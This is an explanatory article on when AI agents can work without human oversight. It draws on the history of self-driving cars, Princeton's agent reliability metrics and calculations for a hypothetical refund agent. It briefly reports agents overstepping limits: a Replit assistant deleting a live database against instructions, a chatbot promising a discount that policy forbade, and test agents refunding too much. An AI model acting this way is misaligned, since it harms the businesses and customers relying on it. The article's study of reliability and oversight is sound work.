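# When can an AI agent work without human oversight? Agent reliability and the precedent of self-driving cars

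## From early demonstrations to cars without drivers, and why agents are compared with them

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task in several steps, choosing its actions and using tools such as a browser, a database or a code editor. Companies use agents to write software, answer customers and process paperwork. In many of these jobs a person still checks the agent's work before it takes effect, and someone eventually has to decide whether the agent can work without that check. People making this decision often look to self-driving cars, which gave near-perfect demonstrations many years before they carried passengers without a driver.

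*Human oversight* means that a person approves, watches or can correct a system's actions before they cause harm. A clerk who approves each refund provides oversight, as does a test driver ready to brake. An auditor who reads the accounts three months later does not, because the money has already gone. The *operating domain* is the set of stated conditions in which a system may act, such as certain streets and weather for a car, or certain tools and sums of money for an agent. A *nine* is a tenfold cut in the failure rate, so 90% success is one nine, 99% is two and 99.9% is three. A nine also needs a unit, such as per mile, per trip or per case, because a car that fails on one mile in a thousand fails on far more than one ten-mile trip in a thousand.

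The calculations use a hypothetical agent that handles refunds for an online shop. It settles 1,000 customer cases a day, in about ten steps each. It reads the complaint, finds the order, checks the delivery record and the shop's refund rules, and then pays or declines the refund.

### Assisting a person and acting alone

The refund agent can draft decisions for a clerk to approve, or it can pay the money itself. Suppose its success rate, the share of attempts graded as successful, is 95%, which leaves 50 bad decisions a day. An attentive clerk can correct most of these in a few minutes each, and the shop may well save money overall. If the agent's decisions are final rather than proposals, the same software with the same success rate gives 50 customers a day the wrong answer or the wrong sum.

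An agent that assists a person can therefore be useful at a success rate that would be too low for an agent acting alone. Coacci (2025), in *As workers fear for AI job cuts*, described an agent that the consultancy McKinsey built to monitor an email address for project proposals from potential clients. A person must check its output, but the time needed to review projects still fell from 20 days to two. By contrast, according to the same article, the Indian company LimeChat wanted its agents to let clients handle 10,000 queries a month with 80% fewer workers, which is hard to imagine if people still read every answer.

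SAE International, a standards body for vehicle engineers, first published its six levels of driving automation in 2014. For questions of oversight, the key difference between levels is who must respond when the system fails. At Level 0 a person does all the driving, perhaps with warnings or emergency braking. A Level 1 system steers or controls speed, and a Level 2 system does both, but the driver must watch the road throughout and step in without any prompt. At Level 3 the driver may look away while the system drives within its operating domain, the conditions it is designed for, but must take over when it signals. At Level 4 the system must bring the car to a safe stop without human help if something breaks or the car reaches the edge of its domain. Level 5 removes the limits on the domain. The driverless taxis now in service are Level 4, and no company offers Level 5.

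A car that crosses a city without a mistake is still Level 2 if its maker relies on the driver to catch later mistakes. Roughly the same holds for agents. A refund agent is close to Level 2 if a clerk must approve every payment, however good the agent's drafts are. To be close to Level 4, it would have to settle every case within its limits or leave the case in a harmless state, with the money unpaid and the customer told to expect a delay.

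Car companies disagree about whether a driver-assistance system can be improved until it needs no driver. Waymo, the driverless-taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, argued in August 2026 that this approach is a "false summit", because neither simulated nor supervised miles can replicate what a system learns with no human backup. Lambert (2026), in *Waymo takes a shot at Tesla's self-driving*, read this as aimed at Tesla, which trains its system on data from customers' cars whose drivers remain legally responsible. Waymo has an obvious interest in making this argument, and Tesla has partly answered it. James (2026), in *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million*, reported that by 3 September 2026 Tesla's taxis had covered over a million miles with no safety monitor in the car. That is too few miles to show much about serious crashes, so the dispute is open. Whoever is right about cars,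 part of Waymo's point also applies to agents. If a clerk quietly corrects the refund agent's bad drafts, the shop's ledger will be full of correct refunds, but it won't show on its own how many of them the agent got right.

### From 1986 to the first driverless service

In 1986, Carnegie Mellon University had a slow van, packed with computers, that drove itself on roads. In 1995, one of its successors steered itself for 98.2% of a journey of about 2,850 miles from Pittsburgh to San Diego. Two researchers worked the accelerator and brake throughout, and steered for the remaining 50 miles or so. Measured by distance, the reliability of the steering alone was a little short of two nines (99%).

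The US military's research agency, DARPA, then ran three races for driverless vehicles. In March 2004 no entrant finished a desert course of about 140 miles, and the best covered just over seven miles. Eighteen months later five vehicles completed a 132-mile desert course, and Stanford University's finished first. In November 2007 six teams finished a course laid out as a small town with other traffic, and Carnegie Mellon won. In 2009 Google started the self-driving project that became Waymo in 2016. Dmitri Dolgov, now Waymo's co-chief executive, told the investment firm a16z in an interview that he was one of about a dozen people who started the project, a number of whom came from these races.

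In about 2014, Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who later led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022, rode around Palo Alto in one of the project's cars. The drive was perfect. In an October 2025 podcast interview with Patel, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, he said he had thought the technology was very close, "and then it still took a long time". Part of the mistake was generalizing from one ride. A car that fails on one ride in ten still gives nine guests out of ten a perfect ride.

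Companies soon began to put dates on the product.

| Date | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| August 2016 | Ford: fully autonomous cars in a commercial ride service in 2021 | Argo AI, the venture Ford backed to build them, closed in 2022 |
| October 2016 | Elon Musk: a Tesla will drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017 | Tesla made no such drive in 2017 |
| November 2017 | General Motors: driverless taxis in large cities in 2019 | Its subsidiary Cruise postponed the launch in July 2019 |
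| March 2018 | Waymo: up to 20,000 Jaguar cars within a few years, enough for about a million trips a day | Waymo reached 500,000 paid rides a week in early 2026 |
| April 2019 | Musk: more than a million Tesla robotaxis in 2020 | Tesla announced a million driverless miles in September 2026 |

These forecasts came from companies that were raising money or selling cars, so they do not fairly represent what engineers believed. All of them were too optimistic, including those from Waymo, which had by far the best cars. Other companies left the field. Uber, which had a test car kill a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, later sold its self-driving unit. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's taxis in December 2024, fourteen months after a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco.

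Waymo opened a paid service near Phoenix in December 2018 with safety drivers still in the cars. In October 2020, it offered the general public rides there with no safety driver. In *Dmitri Dolgov*, an interview from around that time, Fridman introduced the company as one that carried passengers "with nobody in the driver's seat". In China, Baidu got permission for paid driverless rides in parts of Wuhan and Chongqing in August 2022.

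The length of the gap between demonstration and driverless service depends on which events one measures from and to. The Phoenix service came 34 years after the Carnegie Mellon van and about six years after Karpathy's ride, though the service covered only some suburbs with wide roads and dry weather. Karpathy would not say the gap had closed even by 2025, because by self-driving he means something so common that people no longer need a driving licence.

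Waymo's mileage also grew slowly at first and then rapidly. In May 2017 The Verge's *Waymo's self-driving cars are racking up miles faster than ever* put the project's total on public roads at 3 million miles over eight years, before it had any public driverless service. Waymo reached its first million miles with no human driver in January 2023 and its hundredth million about two and a half years later, according to Ashraf, in *Alphabet's Robotaxi Unit Waymo Announces Covering 100M Driverless Miles*. The company announced 200 million in February 2026, as Stocktwits' *Alphabet's Waymo Breaches Fresh Milestone* reported, and had passed 270 million by the end of June, by its own count. By late November the fleet was covering about 6 million driverless miles a week, or a million in little more than a day.

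### What filled the years

Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) is the best short account of the work. It is partly an advertisement and presents the company's own decisions favorably, but it shows what the company put its effort into.

Some of the effort went into sensors and maps. Waymo's cars combine cameras with lidar, which measures distance by laser, and radar, which works through heavy rain, fog and dust. They also carry detailed, continuously updated maps, so the onboard computer can devote its processing power to whatever is new, such as a detour or a temporary stop sign. The software changed too. Early systems had separate modules to detect pedestrians, track cars and notice that a light had turned green. Waymo found this arrangement impossible to maintain as the service grew, so it moved to a few large models.

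A guest on a demonstration ride would not see much of the rest of the work. Waymo built a separate safety system that checks every path the driving software proposes and blocks any that would exceed physical limits, break traffic law or risk a collision. It built simulators in which the surrounding traffic reacts to the car, because in a replayed recording the car behind keeps to its recorded path even if the simulated car brakes early. Waymo also built an automated critic that grades the driving for safety, legality and comfort, both on the road and in simulation, so that the driving software does not evaluate itself.

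All this is meant to deal with the *long tail*, the many kinds of situation that are each rare but together common enough to matter. An American who drives 13,500 miles a year would meet a once-in-a-million-miles event about once in 74 years, and could reasonably never think about it. A fleet that covers 6 million miles a week would meet it about six times a week. A demonstration ride is unlikely to include it.

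The refund agent's owner would have similar work to do. The shop could write a fixed rule that blocks any refund larger than the order, set up a test shop with simulated customers who answer back and change their story, and have someone other than the agent's builder grade the results. None of this would make the agent look better in a sales demonstration on the twenty ordinary complaints.

Companies spent some of those years getting regulatory approval. Amazon's Zoox builds a taxi with no steering wheel or manual brakes, but US safety standards were written for cars that have both. *Amazon's Zoox Wins First US Approval for Paid Robotaxis Without Human Controls* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that Zoox could offer only free rides until federal regulators granted it an exemption at the end of July 2026, the first of its kind. Karpathy also counted law, insurance and public attitudes as part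 of the job, and asked what the equivalent of people putting a traffic cone on a Waymo to stop it would be for agents.

### Driverless taxis at the end of 2026

Waymo is well ahead of the other American operators. Its paid rides grew from 50,000 a week in May 2024 to 500,000 in early 2026, according to Oh, a journalist at Sherwood News. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, counted 4,488 vehicles in Waymo's recall filings of November 2026 and judged it very unlikely that Waymo would meet its target of a million paid rides a week by the end of the year. The industry still seems to miss its forecasts, but now by months, and for a service that is already operating.

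Tesla runs taxis with no safety monitor in seven cities in Texas and Florida, most recently Fort Worth, where service began in November 2026, according to *特斯拉Robotaxi沃斯堡上线，无安全员服务开启* (2026) from the Chinese technology site IT之家. Zoox's exemption covers up to 2,500 vehicles a year for two years, and the company planned to begin with paid rides in Las Vegas, according to Inland News Today's *Amazon's Zoox to begin charging for rides in Las Vegas* (2026). Motional, owned by Hyundai, started paid driverless rides there in December 2026 with a handful of cars, according to Dnistran's *Hyundai's Robotaxi Service Is Now Fully Driverless*. In China, Baidu, Pony.ai and WeRide all run driverless taxis. Baidu reported a peak of over 250,000 driverless rides a week in the autumn of 2025, in the same range as Waymo at the time.

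Permission to drive without a human always applies to a particular operating domain, and a regulator can withdraw part of it. On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on Highway 101 south of San Francisco. The next day, another tried to pass police vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company from the state's freeways, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety" (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Waymo then stopped carrying passengers on freeways in its other markets too.

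Waymo had driven on California freeways for years before it took public passengers there in November 2025, so the launch was hardly careless. It had also tried to fix the problem. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* reports that the company paused freeway rides in May over construction zones, told federal regulators in June of more than a dozen incursions into closed work zones, and later resumed the rides. These incidents don't contradict Waymo's crash figures, which are far lower than those for human drivers, and the one on Highway 101 caused no collision or injury. But a system with a good average safety record can still have a persistent fault in one kind of situation, and the regulator acted on that fault. Rides on ordinary streets continued, while on freeways Waymo went back to testing with a trained specialist in the car.

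People may still help a car that has nobody in the driver's seat. Karpathy called the empty seat "a little bit deceiving" because remote centres employ people who help the cars, and said that the industry had moved the person to a place where passengers cannot see them. He added that he did not know the details of Waymo's system. Waymo says that when a car's software is uncertain, for example about which lane is open, it can send a question to a remote worker, and that the software keeps control of the driving while it waits and after it gets the answer. The remote worker does much less than a driver, but the car still gets some human help. If driverless cars are the model for an agent without oversight, the comparison needs to include these workers and consider who would answer the agent's questions.

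### Karpathy's march of nines

Karpathy attributes the long wait to what he calls a "march of nines". A demonstration that works 90% of the time has achieved the first nine. The product needs a second, a third, a fourth and perhaps a fifth, and in his view "every single nine is the same amount of work". He thought the team at Tesla got through two or three nines during his five years there, with more still to go. He applied the same reasoning to AI agents and expected them to need about a decade. His low opinion of the agents of that time is now out of date, and he revised it himself for coding agents within months, but the claim about nines does not depend on it.

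The arithmetic is clearest in failures. If *s* is the success rate, the number of nines is −log₁₀(1 − *s*), and each extra nine divides the failures by ten. For the refund agent, with 1,000 cases a day:

| Success rate | Nines | Failures | Failures a day that the latest nine removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1 | 100 a day | – |
| 99% | 2 | 10 a day | 90 |
| 99.9% | 3 | 1 a day | 9 |
| 99.99% | 4 | 1 every 10 days | 0.9 |
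| 99.999% | 5 | 1 every 100 days | 0.09 |

Going from 90% to 99% means that the staff who handle complaints face 10 angry customers a day instead of 100. The last column shows why the later nines are hard to justify. If Karpathy is right, the fourth nine takes as much work as the second but removes only a hundredth as many failures. A business will pay for it only if each remaining failure is very expensive.

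So the number of nines an agent needs depends on the harm it can do. Karpathy limited his claim about the wide gap between demonstration and product to cases where failure would do too much harm. He included software that handles real people's data, where one mistake might leak millions of Social Security numbers, but exempted "vibe coding", casual programming in which the user lets a model write the code and hardly reads it. Patel added that if a human driver makes a mistake about every seven years, a coding agent with the same error rate would make one much sooner, because it writes code constantly and would get through seven years' worth of work in far less time.

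The claim is weak evidence because it is one engineer's impression of one company, he was unsure whether the count was two nines or three, and he did not specify units for failures or work. Taken at face value, two or three nines in five years means 20 to 30 months per nine, and going from one nine to five at that pace would take seven to ten years. That is close to his estimate of a decade for agents, but he described that estimate as an intuition from some 15 years in the field, not a calculation.

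The work needed to add each nine of reliability probably isn't constant. It increases as failures become rarer, because they are harder to find. At 90% success, the refund agent's owner sees ten failures in the first hundred cases, on the first morning, and can start fixing them. At 99.99%, it takes 100,000 cases, or a hundred days, to see ten. But the means of finding failures also improve as a service grows. Waymo's fleet now drives six times as many driverless miles in a week as it had driven in total by January 2023, and its simulators add far more. Even if each nine took the same amount of work, a larger team or better tools could finish that work sooner.

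Patel put two objections of this kind to Karpathy. He suggested that much of the time spent on cars went into basic perception and common sense, which today's large models already have, so giving an agent a new job might be more like taking a working car to a new city. Karpathy doubted that the models already had so much of what was needed, and said they still had many gaps. Patel also pointed out that another copy of a model costs far less than another car. Karpathy agreed, and expected software to spread faster than anything that touches the physical world. If Patel is right on both points, each nine will take less time and money to reach, but a refund agent that is 99% reliable will still make ten mistakes a day.

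Developers can measure whether each nine takes the same amount of work more easily for agents than for cars. The shop in the example could keep a fixed set of old refund cases, run each new version of the agent on them, and record the failures and the hours its engineers spent. After cutting the failure rate tenfold two or three times, the shop would know more about the work needed for the next tenfold cut than Karpathy could tell from memory.

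## Defining what counts as a failure

A success rate measures how often an agent fails, but not which cases it fails on or how much harm each failure does. Suppose two versions of the refund agent each settle 90% of cases correctly. One fails on every order paid for with a gift card and on nothing else. The shop can spot this within days, send gift-card orders to a clerk and let the agent handle the rest. The other fails on a random tenth of its cases, so a clerk would have to check all 1,000 cases a day to find the 100 that are wrong.

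The harm from failures can differ just as much. An agent that misformats one reply in ten and an agent that deletes the customer's records in one case in ten both score 90%. In 2025, an AI assistant from the coding company Replit deleted a live database despite instructions not to. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor et al., 2026) cites this among several cases in which agents that had looked capable in testing failed in use.

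A group at Princeton University compared how engineers in fields such as aviation, nuclear power, car making and process control treat reliability. Consistency, robustness, predictability and safety came up repeatedly. The group wrote twelve metrics that apply these four concerns to AI agents, each scored from 0 to 1, where higher is better.

### The four dimensions and their metrics

*Consistency* is how similarly an agent behaves when it repeats a task under the same conditions. *Outcome consistency* is the most important of its four metrics. If *p* is the share of a task's runs that succeed, the task scores (2*p* − 1)², and the agent's score is the average over all tasks. With five runs, a task scores 1 if all succeed or all fail, 0.36 if four succeed, and 0.04 if three succeed.

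If an agent handles ten refund cases five times each and succeeds in 45 of the 50 runs, its success rate is 90% regardless of where the failures fall. Outcome consistency is 1 if all five failures fall on one case, but (5 × 1 + 5 × 0.36) / 10 = 0.68 if they fall on five different cases. The metric therefore distinguishes the gift-card version from the random one.

Two more consistency metrics compare an agent's actions from run to run. One compares the mix of action types and the other their order, which matters to an auditor who must follow what the agent did. The last metric, resource consistency, falls as cost and running time vary more between runs. If they typically vary by 20% of their average, the score is e^(−0.2), or about 0.82.

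*Robustness* is how well performance holds up when conditions change. *Prompt robustness* is the success rate on reworded instructions divided by the success rate on the original wording, capped at 1. An agent whose success rate drops from 90% to 81% scores 0.90. A refund agent needs prompt robustness because customers word similar complaints differently. Two other metrics use the same ratio, one for faults, such as a tool timing out, and one for changes in the environment, such as a renamed database field.

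*Predictability* is how well an agent's stated confidence indicates whether it has succeeded. *Calibration* is 1 minus the average gap between average confidence and success rate across groups of cases with similar confidence, weighted by group size. The formula is 1 − Σ(*n*/*N*)|*y* − *c*|, where *n* is the number of cases in a group, *N* the total, *y* the group's success rate and *c* its average confidence. Suppose the refund agent reports 95% confidence in 80 cases and gets 72 right, and reports 60% confidence in another 20 and gets 18 right. Its success rate is 90% in both groups, so the gaps are 0.05 and 0.30, and calibration is 1 − (0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.30) = 0.90.

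*Discrimination* measures whether confidence is higher on successes than on failures. It is the share of all possible pairs of one success and one failure in which the success had the higher confidence. For example, three successes at 95%, 90% and 80% and two failures at 85% and 60% make six pairs. The success has the higher confidence in five of them, so discrimination is 5/6, or 0.83. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance.

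If an agent reports 90% confidence on every case and is right on 90% of them, its calibration score is a perfect 1, but the clerk still can't tell which tenth to check. An agent that overstates its confidence may be more useful if its confidence is lowest on the cases it gets wrong, because the shop can send the lowest tenth to a person. The third predictability metric, the Brier score, reflects both calibration and how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. It is 1 minus the average squared difference between the confidence and the result, where success is 1 and failure is 0.

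*Safety* here means only how often an agent breaks its rules while doing legitimate work and how much harm results. *Compliance* is the share of tasks with no violation. *Harm severity* covers only tasks with a violation. Each task gets a weight based on its worst violation (0.25 for low severity, 0.5 for medium and 1 for high), and the score is 1 minus the average weight, so a higher score means milder violations. If an agent breaks a rule in 4 of 100 tasks, with three low-severity violations and one high-severity violation, compliance is 0.96, the average weight is 1.75 / 4 = 0.44, and harm severity is 0.56.

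The overall reliability score is the plain average of consistency, robustness and predictability. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out because severe violations are rare and would barely change an average. If safety were included, an agent that behaved well 99% of the time and did catastrophic harm in the other 1% would score almost as high as one that never did harm. They recommend treating safety as a hard constraint, so that good scores elsewhere cannot offset any decline in it.

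Their combined safety score has a milder form of the same problem. The score is 1 minus the product of the violation rate and the average weight, so the agent in the last example gets a near-perfect 1 − 0.04 × 0.44 = 0.98, even though it would commit ten severe violations a day if it handled 1,000 cases.

### What the Princeton tests found

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two benchmarks (sets of test tasks). GAIA has 165 questions that require web searches, work with files and several steps of reasoning. In τ-bench, the agent handles customer service for an airline, talking with a simulated customer and changing bookings in a database. They used only the 26 airline tasks that other researchers had verified, because the rest contain errors.

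The group ran every task five times, with the models' randomness setting at zero where users can change it. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, wrote five rewordings of each task, with typos and abbreviations like those of real users. The group also injected faults into a fifth of the tool calls, renamed fields and changed date formats. After each task, they asked the agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100. GPT-4o then checked the transcripts for violations such as refunding more than the customer had paid, opening an account based only on a name, or giving in to threats of a complaint.

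Princeton University's public dashboard, the *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, shows the results. The τ-bench scores below come from Princeton's *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, the matching pages for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5, and the page for Google's models.

| | Claude 3 Haiku | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Released | March 2024 | December 2025 | April 2026 | May 2026 |
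| Success rate | 20.5% | 60.3% | 79.5% | 80.8% |
| Outcome consistency | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| Prompt robustness | 1.00 | 0.87 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| Calibration | 0.33 | 0.73 | 0.89 | 0.81 |
| Discrimination | 0.41 | 0.57 | 0.72 | 0.52 |
| Compliance | 0.36 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| Harm severity | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.75 |

GPT-5.5 succeeds almost four times as often as Claude 3 Haiku, but its outcome consistency is only slightly higher. This is partly because Claude 3 Haiku fails so steadily, which counts as consistent. A consistency score therefore means little without the success rate. In a cleaner comparison, Princeton University's *Benchmark* page for GAIA shows the success rate rising from 33.2% for GPT-5.2 to 62.8% for GPT-5.5, while outcome consistency went from 0.58 to 0.60. GPT-5.5 solves far more of these questions but is about as likely to give mixed results when it repeats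 one.

Calibration has improved a great deal, but discrimination has improved much less evenly. Gemini 3.5 Flash gets four in five τ-bench tasks right, but its confidence is barely better than chance at distinguishing those tasks from the ones it gets wrong. An agent needs good discrimination if it is to act alone when it is confident and ask a person when it is not. Rabanser and colleagues found that on τ-bench this approach would hardly have helped with most models, and that only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did modestly better than chance.

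The agents handled broken tools and renamed fields well, but handled reworded tasks less well. Gemini 3.1 Pro has a success rate of 82.1% on τ-bench and a prompt robustness of 0.84, so its success rate on the reworded tasks is about 69%. Surprisingly, typos and abbreviations lowered success rates more than server errors did. One plausible reason is that an agent can detect a server error and try again, but an agent that has misread a request carries on with no sign that anything is wrong.

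Newer models break far fewer rules, and their most common remaining violations are wrong charges and refunds. If the refund agent only matched GPT-5.5's compliance of 0.94, it would break a rule in about 60 cases a day, although the test tasks are probably harder than ordinary complaints. Rabanser and colleagues describe most violations as low to moderate in severity and severe ones as rare, which is fair across all tasks. But at least one of GPT-5.5's few violations must have been severe, because its harm severity of 0.40 implies an average weight of 0.6, above the weight for a medium violation.

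The headline finding is that 24 months of rapid gains in accuracy brought only small gains in reliability. On the average of the two benchmarks, the weakest agent succeeds 16.7% of the time and has an overall reliability of 0.69. The most reliable agent scores 0.87 and succeeds 74.6% of the time. The gain in reliability looks small on this scale because even the weakest agent starts high. Failing the same task every time counts as consistent, and tool faults have little effect on nearly all the agents. Between these two agents, the failure rate falls by about 70% and the shortfall from perfect reliability by nearly 60%, so the gap between the two trends is narrower by this measure. Results for single metrics, such as GPT-5.5's consistency on GAIA, are better evidence than the overall score that reliability lags behind accuracy.

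Older accounts of this work give lower figures for consistency because the first version of the formula had a statistical error. It gave a score of zero to every task with mixed results, so four successes out of five scored the same as three. Princeton University credits four outside readers with spotting the mistake. *New Paper*, a post by Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan about the preprint, gives a range of 30% to 75% for outcome consistency, based on the uncorrected formula. The corrected averages run from 0.55 to 0.87.

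### Objections to the measurements

Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that two benchmarks are a narrow sample of what agents do, and 26 customer-service tasks are very few. The paper describes five runs per task, but the τ-bench percentages on the dashboard fit only three. For example, 79.5% is 62 successes in 78 attempts. If there were three runs, the difference in compliance between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 is a single attempt. Small differences in the table are therefore not worth interpreting, but large ones, such as the rise in calibration, are safe enough to interpret.

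Each benchmark also used a single *scaffold*, the program that gives the model tools and carries out its actions. Changing the scaffold can change the results greatly. On CORE-Bench Hard, which tests whether agents can reproduce published research, Princeton University's *Claude Opus 4.5* page lists a success rate of 77.8% with the scaffold Claude Code. Princeton's *Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025)* lists 42.2% and 33.3% for the same model with two other scaffolds. The lowest score came with the general-purpose scaffold that the reliability study used for GAIA. A company should therefore measure the whole agent it plans to use, and not rely on published scores for the model inside it.

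The safety scores depend on an AI judge, GPT-4o, which can be wrong. It is older than most of the agents it graded, and it had to rate violations as medium or high severity, a distinction on which people would often disagree. Rabanser and colleagues list this among their limitations and plan to add human checks.

The choice of metrics and weights is partly a matter of taste. Equal weights for consistency, robustness and predictability aren't tailored to any particular use, and consistency is a drawback in a brainstorming tool that should offer different ideas each time. The group replies that users should change the weights or drop a dimension to fit their purpose. They also chose the metrics before running the experiments, so that their expectations about the results could not influence the choice.

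One of the choices does blur the line between reliability and accuracy, because the overall average measures predictability by the Brier score alone. An agent that states its true success rate *s* on every case has a Brier score of 1 − *s*(1 − *s*), which is 0.75 at 50% success and 0.91 at 90%. Its confidence is equally unhelpful to the clerk at both rates, since it is the same on every case. Some of the measured gain in reliability is therefore a gain in accuracy, which if anything strengthens the claim that reliability lags behind.

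A more basic objection is that these measures become redundant once agents are capable enough, because an agent that is always right is also consistent and can be certain every time. Rabanser and colleagues accept this at 100% accuracy but consider it irrelevant to present agents, since two agents with the same imperfect success rate can fail in very different ways. For outcome consistency, their reply weakens as success rates rise, because an agent with an average success rate *s* of at least 50% cannot have an outcome consistency below (2*s* − 1)². This minimum is 0.36 at 80% success, 0.64 at 90% and 0.96 at 99%. Measuring consistency therefore adds a lot of information at 80% success but very little at 99%.

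Nothing similar applies to severity, because a success rate doesn't limit how much harm the failures do. An agent that is right in 99% of cases may do trivial or ruinous harm in the rest. In their post, Rabanser and colleagues estimate, from judgment rather than measurement, that autonomous work with high stakes needs three to five nines of reliability (99.9% to 99.999%) before the nature of the failures stops mattering. They doubt that agents built on language models are on track to get there. A straight line through their results would reach perfect reliability in three years, but they reject this projection because they agree with Karpathy that every nine is equally hard. They offer no more evidence for this view than he did.

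### A failure definition for the refund agent

General metrics are a starting point, but the shop has to decide what counts as a failure. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, argue that a claim about reliability is meaningful only if it comes with a definition of failure, a description of the operating conditions and evidence. They count both wrong results and unacceptable conduct, such as privacy breaches and unauthorized actions, as failures. Engineers have traditionally defined reliability as the probability that a system works without failure for a stated period under stated conditions. Rabanser and colleagues don't apply that definition to agents in general, because a general agent may meet any website, tool or request. A refund agent does one job for one shop, so the shop can write down what counts as a failure.

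The unit is one customer case, and each case ends in one of three ways. The costs are invented averages for the calculations.

| Result | What it includes | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Success | The right decision and the right sum, or a referral to a clerk with the money unpaid | – |
| Wrong refund | Paying a refund that the shop's rules forbid, refusing one that they allow, paying the wrong sum, or promising the customer any of these | about $150 |
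| Data exposure | Revealing a customer's personal data to anyone who has no right to it, even if the refund is correct | about $50,000 |

The $150 covers the money lost or owed and the staff time to correct the case. The $50,000 covers legal advice, notices to customers and compensation. A case that involves both kinds of failure counts as a data exposure.

Promises are on the list because a company may have to honor what its agent tells a customer. Air Canada's chatbot told a man that he could claim a bereavement discount after his journey, which the airline's policy did not allow. Air Canada argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, but a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to pay damages.

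Referrals count as successes because the agent would otherwise have to guess. Pan and colleagues likewise treat a system as reliable when it recognizes that it lacks support for a conclusion and passes the matter to a person. But an agent that referred every case would have a perfect record and be useless, so the shop should record the share of referrals separately. It should also count any case the agent settles outside its operating domain as a failure, even if the customer happens to get the right sum.

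Some rule violations do no harm. Rabanser and colleagues give the example of an agent that skips the identity check for a caller who turns out to be the account holder. An impostor could use the same shortcut, however. If the refund agent skips a check in this way, the shop should log a near miss, not a data exposure priced at $50,000. Near misses are worth logging because they will be far more common than exposures and can show where an exposure is likely to come from. The shop should also log a correct refund with a badly formatted reply, with no cost attached.

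To find failures, the shop also has to grade a random sample of closed cases against the definition. Customers who get too little will complain, but those who get too much mostly won't, so complaints alone would make the agent look better than it is.

At these costs, one data exposure is as expensive as 333 wrong refunds. The Princeton metrics weight a high-severity violation only four times as heavily as a low-severity one. Suppose one version of the agent makes 40 wrong refunds a day and exposes a customer's data once every ten days. It succeeds in just under 96% of cases and costs the shop an average of $11,000 a day, with $6,000 from wrong refunds and $5,000 from data exposures. A version that makes 60 wrong refunds a day and never exposes any data succeeds in only 94% of cases but costs $9,000 a day.

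## Calculating success over many steps

The refund agent takes about ten steps to settle a case, and a mistake at any of them can ruin the result. If it reads the wrong delivery record, it will probably pay the wrong sum even if it does everything else well. Suppose every step succeeds with probability *p*, a mistake at one step doesn't change the chance of a mistake at another, and the agent never repairs a mistake. The chance that two steps both succeed is *p* × *p*, and the chance that all *n* steps succeed is *p*ⁿ.

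At 99% per step, ten steps give 0.99¹⁰ = 90.4%, or about 96 failures in a day's 1,000 cases. At 99.9% per step they give 99.0%, or about 10 failures. Longer tasks are much less forgiving:

| Success per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90.4% | 36.6% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99.0% | 90.5% | 36.8% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99.0% | 90.5% |

When failures are rare, the failure rate of the whole case is close to *n*(1 − *p*). A ten-step case therefore has about one nine fewer than each step, and a hundred-step case has about two fewer. To get a share *s* of its cases right, the shop needs a success rate of *s*^(1/*n*) per step. For example, getting 99.9% of ten-step cases right takes a success rate of about 99.99% per step.

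### Uneven steps, clustered errors and repairs

Some steps are harder than others, but this hardly changes the overall success rate if the average per step stays the same. Ten steps at 99% each give an overall rate of 90.4%, while nine at 99.9% and one at 90.9%, which also average 99%, give 90.1%. Uneven difficulty does affect which steps engineers should improve. Raising the weak step to 99% lifts the overall rate to 98.1%, while making the other nine perfect lifts it only to 90.9%.

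Errors that cluster on the same cases change the total much more. If each of the ten steps fails on 1% of cases, daily failures can range from 10, if the same cases fail at every step, to 100, if no case fails at more than one step. The *p*ⁿ formula, which assumes that errors are independent, gives 96, close to the worst case. Suppose instead that each step succeeds on 99.9% of ordinary cases, which make up 95% of the total, and on 81.9% of the other 5%, which involve gift cards. The average step still succeeds 99% of the time, but the agent fails about 53 cases a day. A shop that tests each step separately and multiplies the success rates may therefore overestimate its failures.

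An agent can also repair its errors, for example by rereading the order when the sum it is about to pay looks too large. If it repairs a share *r* of them, the failure rate per step falls from 1 − *p* to (1 − *p*)(1 − *r*). Repairing nine errors in ten therefore raises a 99% success rate per step to 99.9%, and the 96 daily failures fall to about 10. There is some evidence that newer models repair more of their errors. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) examines transcripts of failed runs by two OpenAI models. A 2023 version of GPT-4 kept repeating an action that didn't work in 12 of 31 failed runs. The newer model, o1, did so in 2 of 32, although it gave up too early in half of its failed runs.

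But checking can also introduce errors. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026), a paper on human judgment in autonomous AI systems, cites tests in which models changed some correct answers to wrong ones when researchers prompted them to reconsider. Even a low rate of such mistakes matters, because correct steps far outnumber wrong ones. If the refund agent's checking repairs nine errors in ten but spoils one correct step in a thousand, the spoiled steps double its failures from about 10 a day to about 20.

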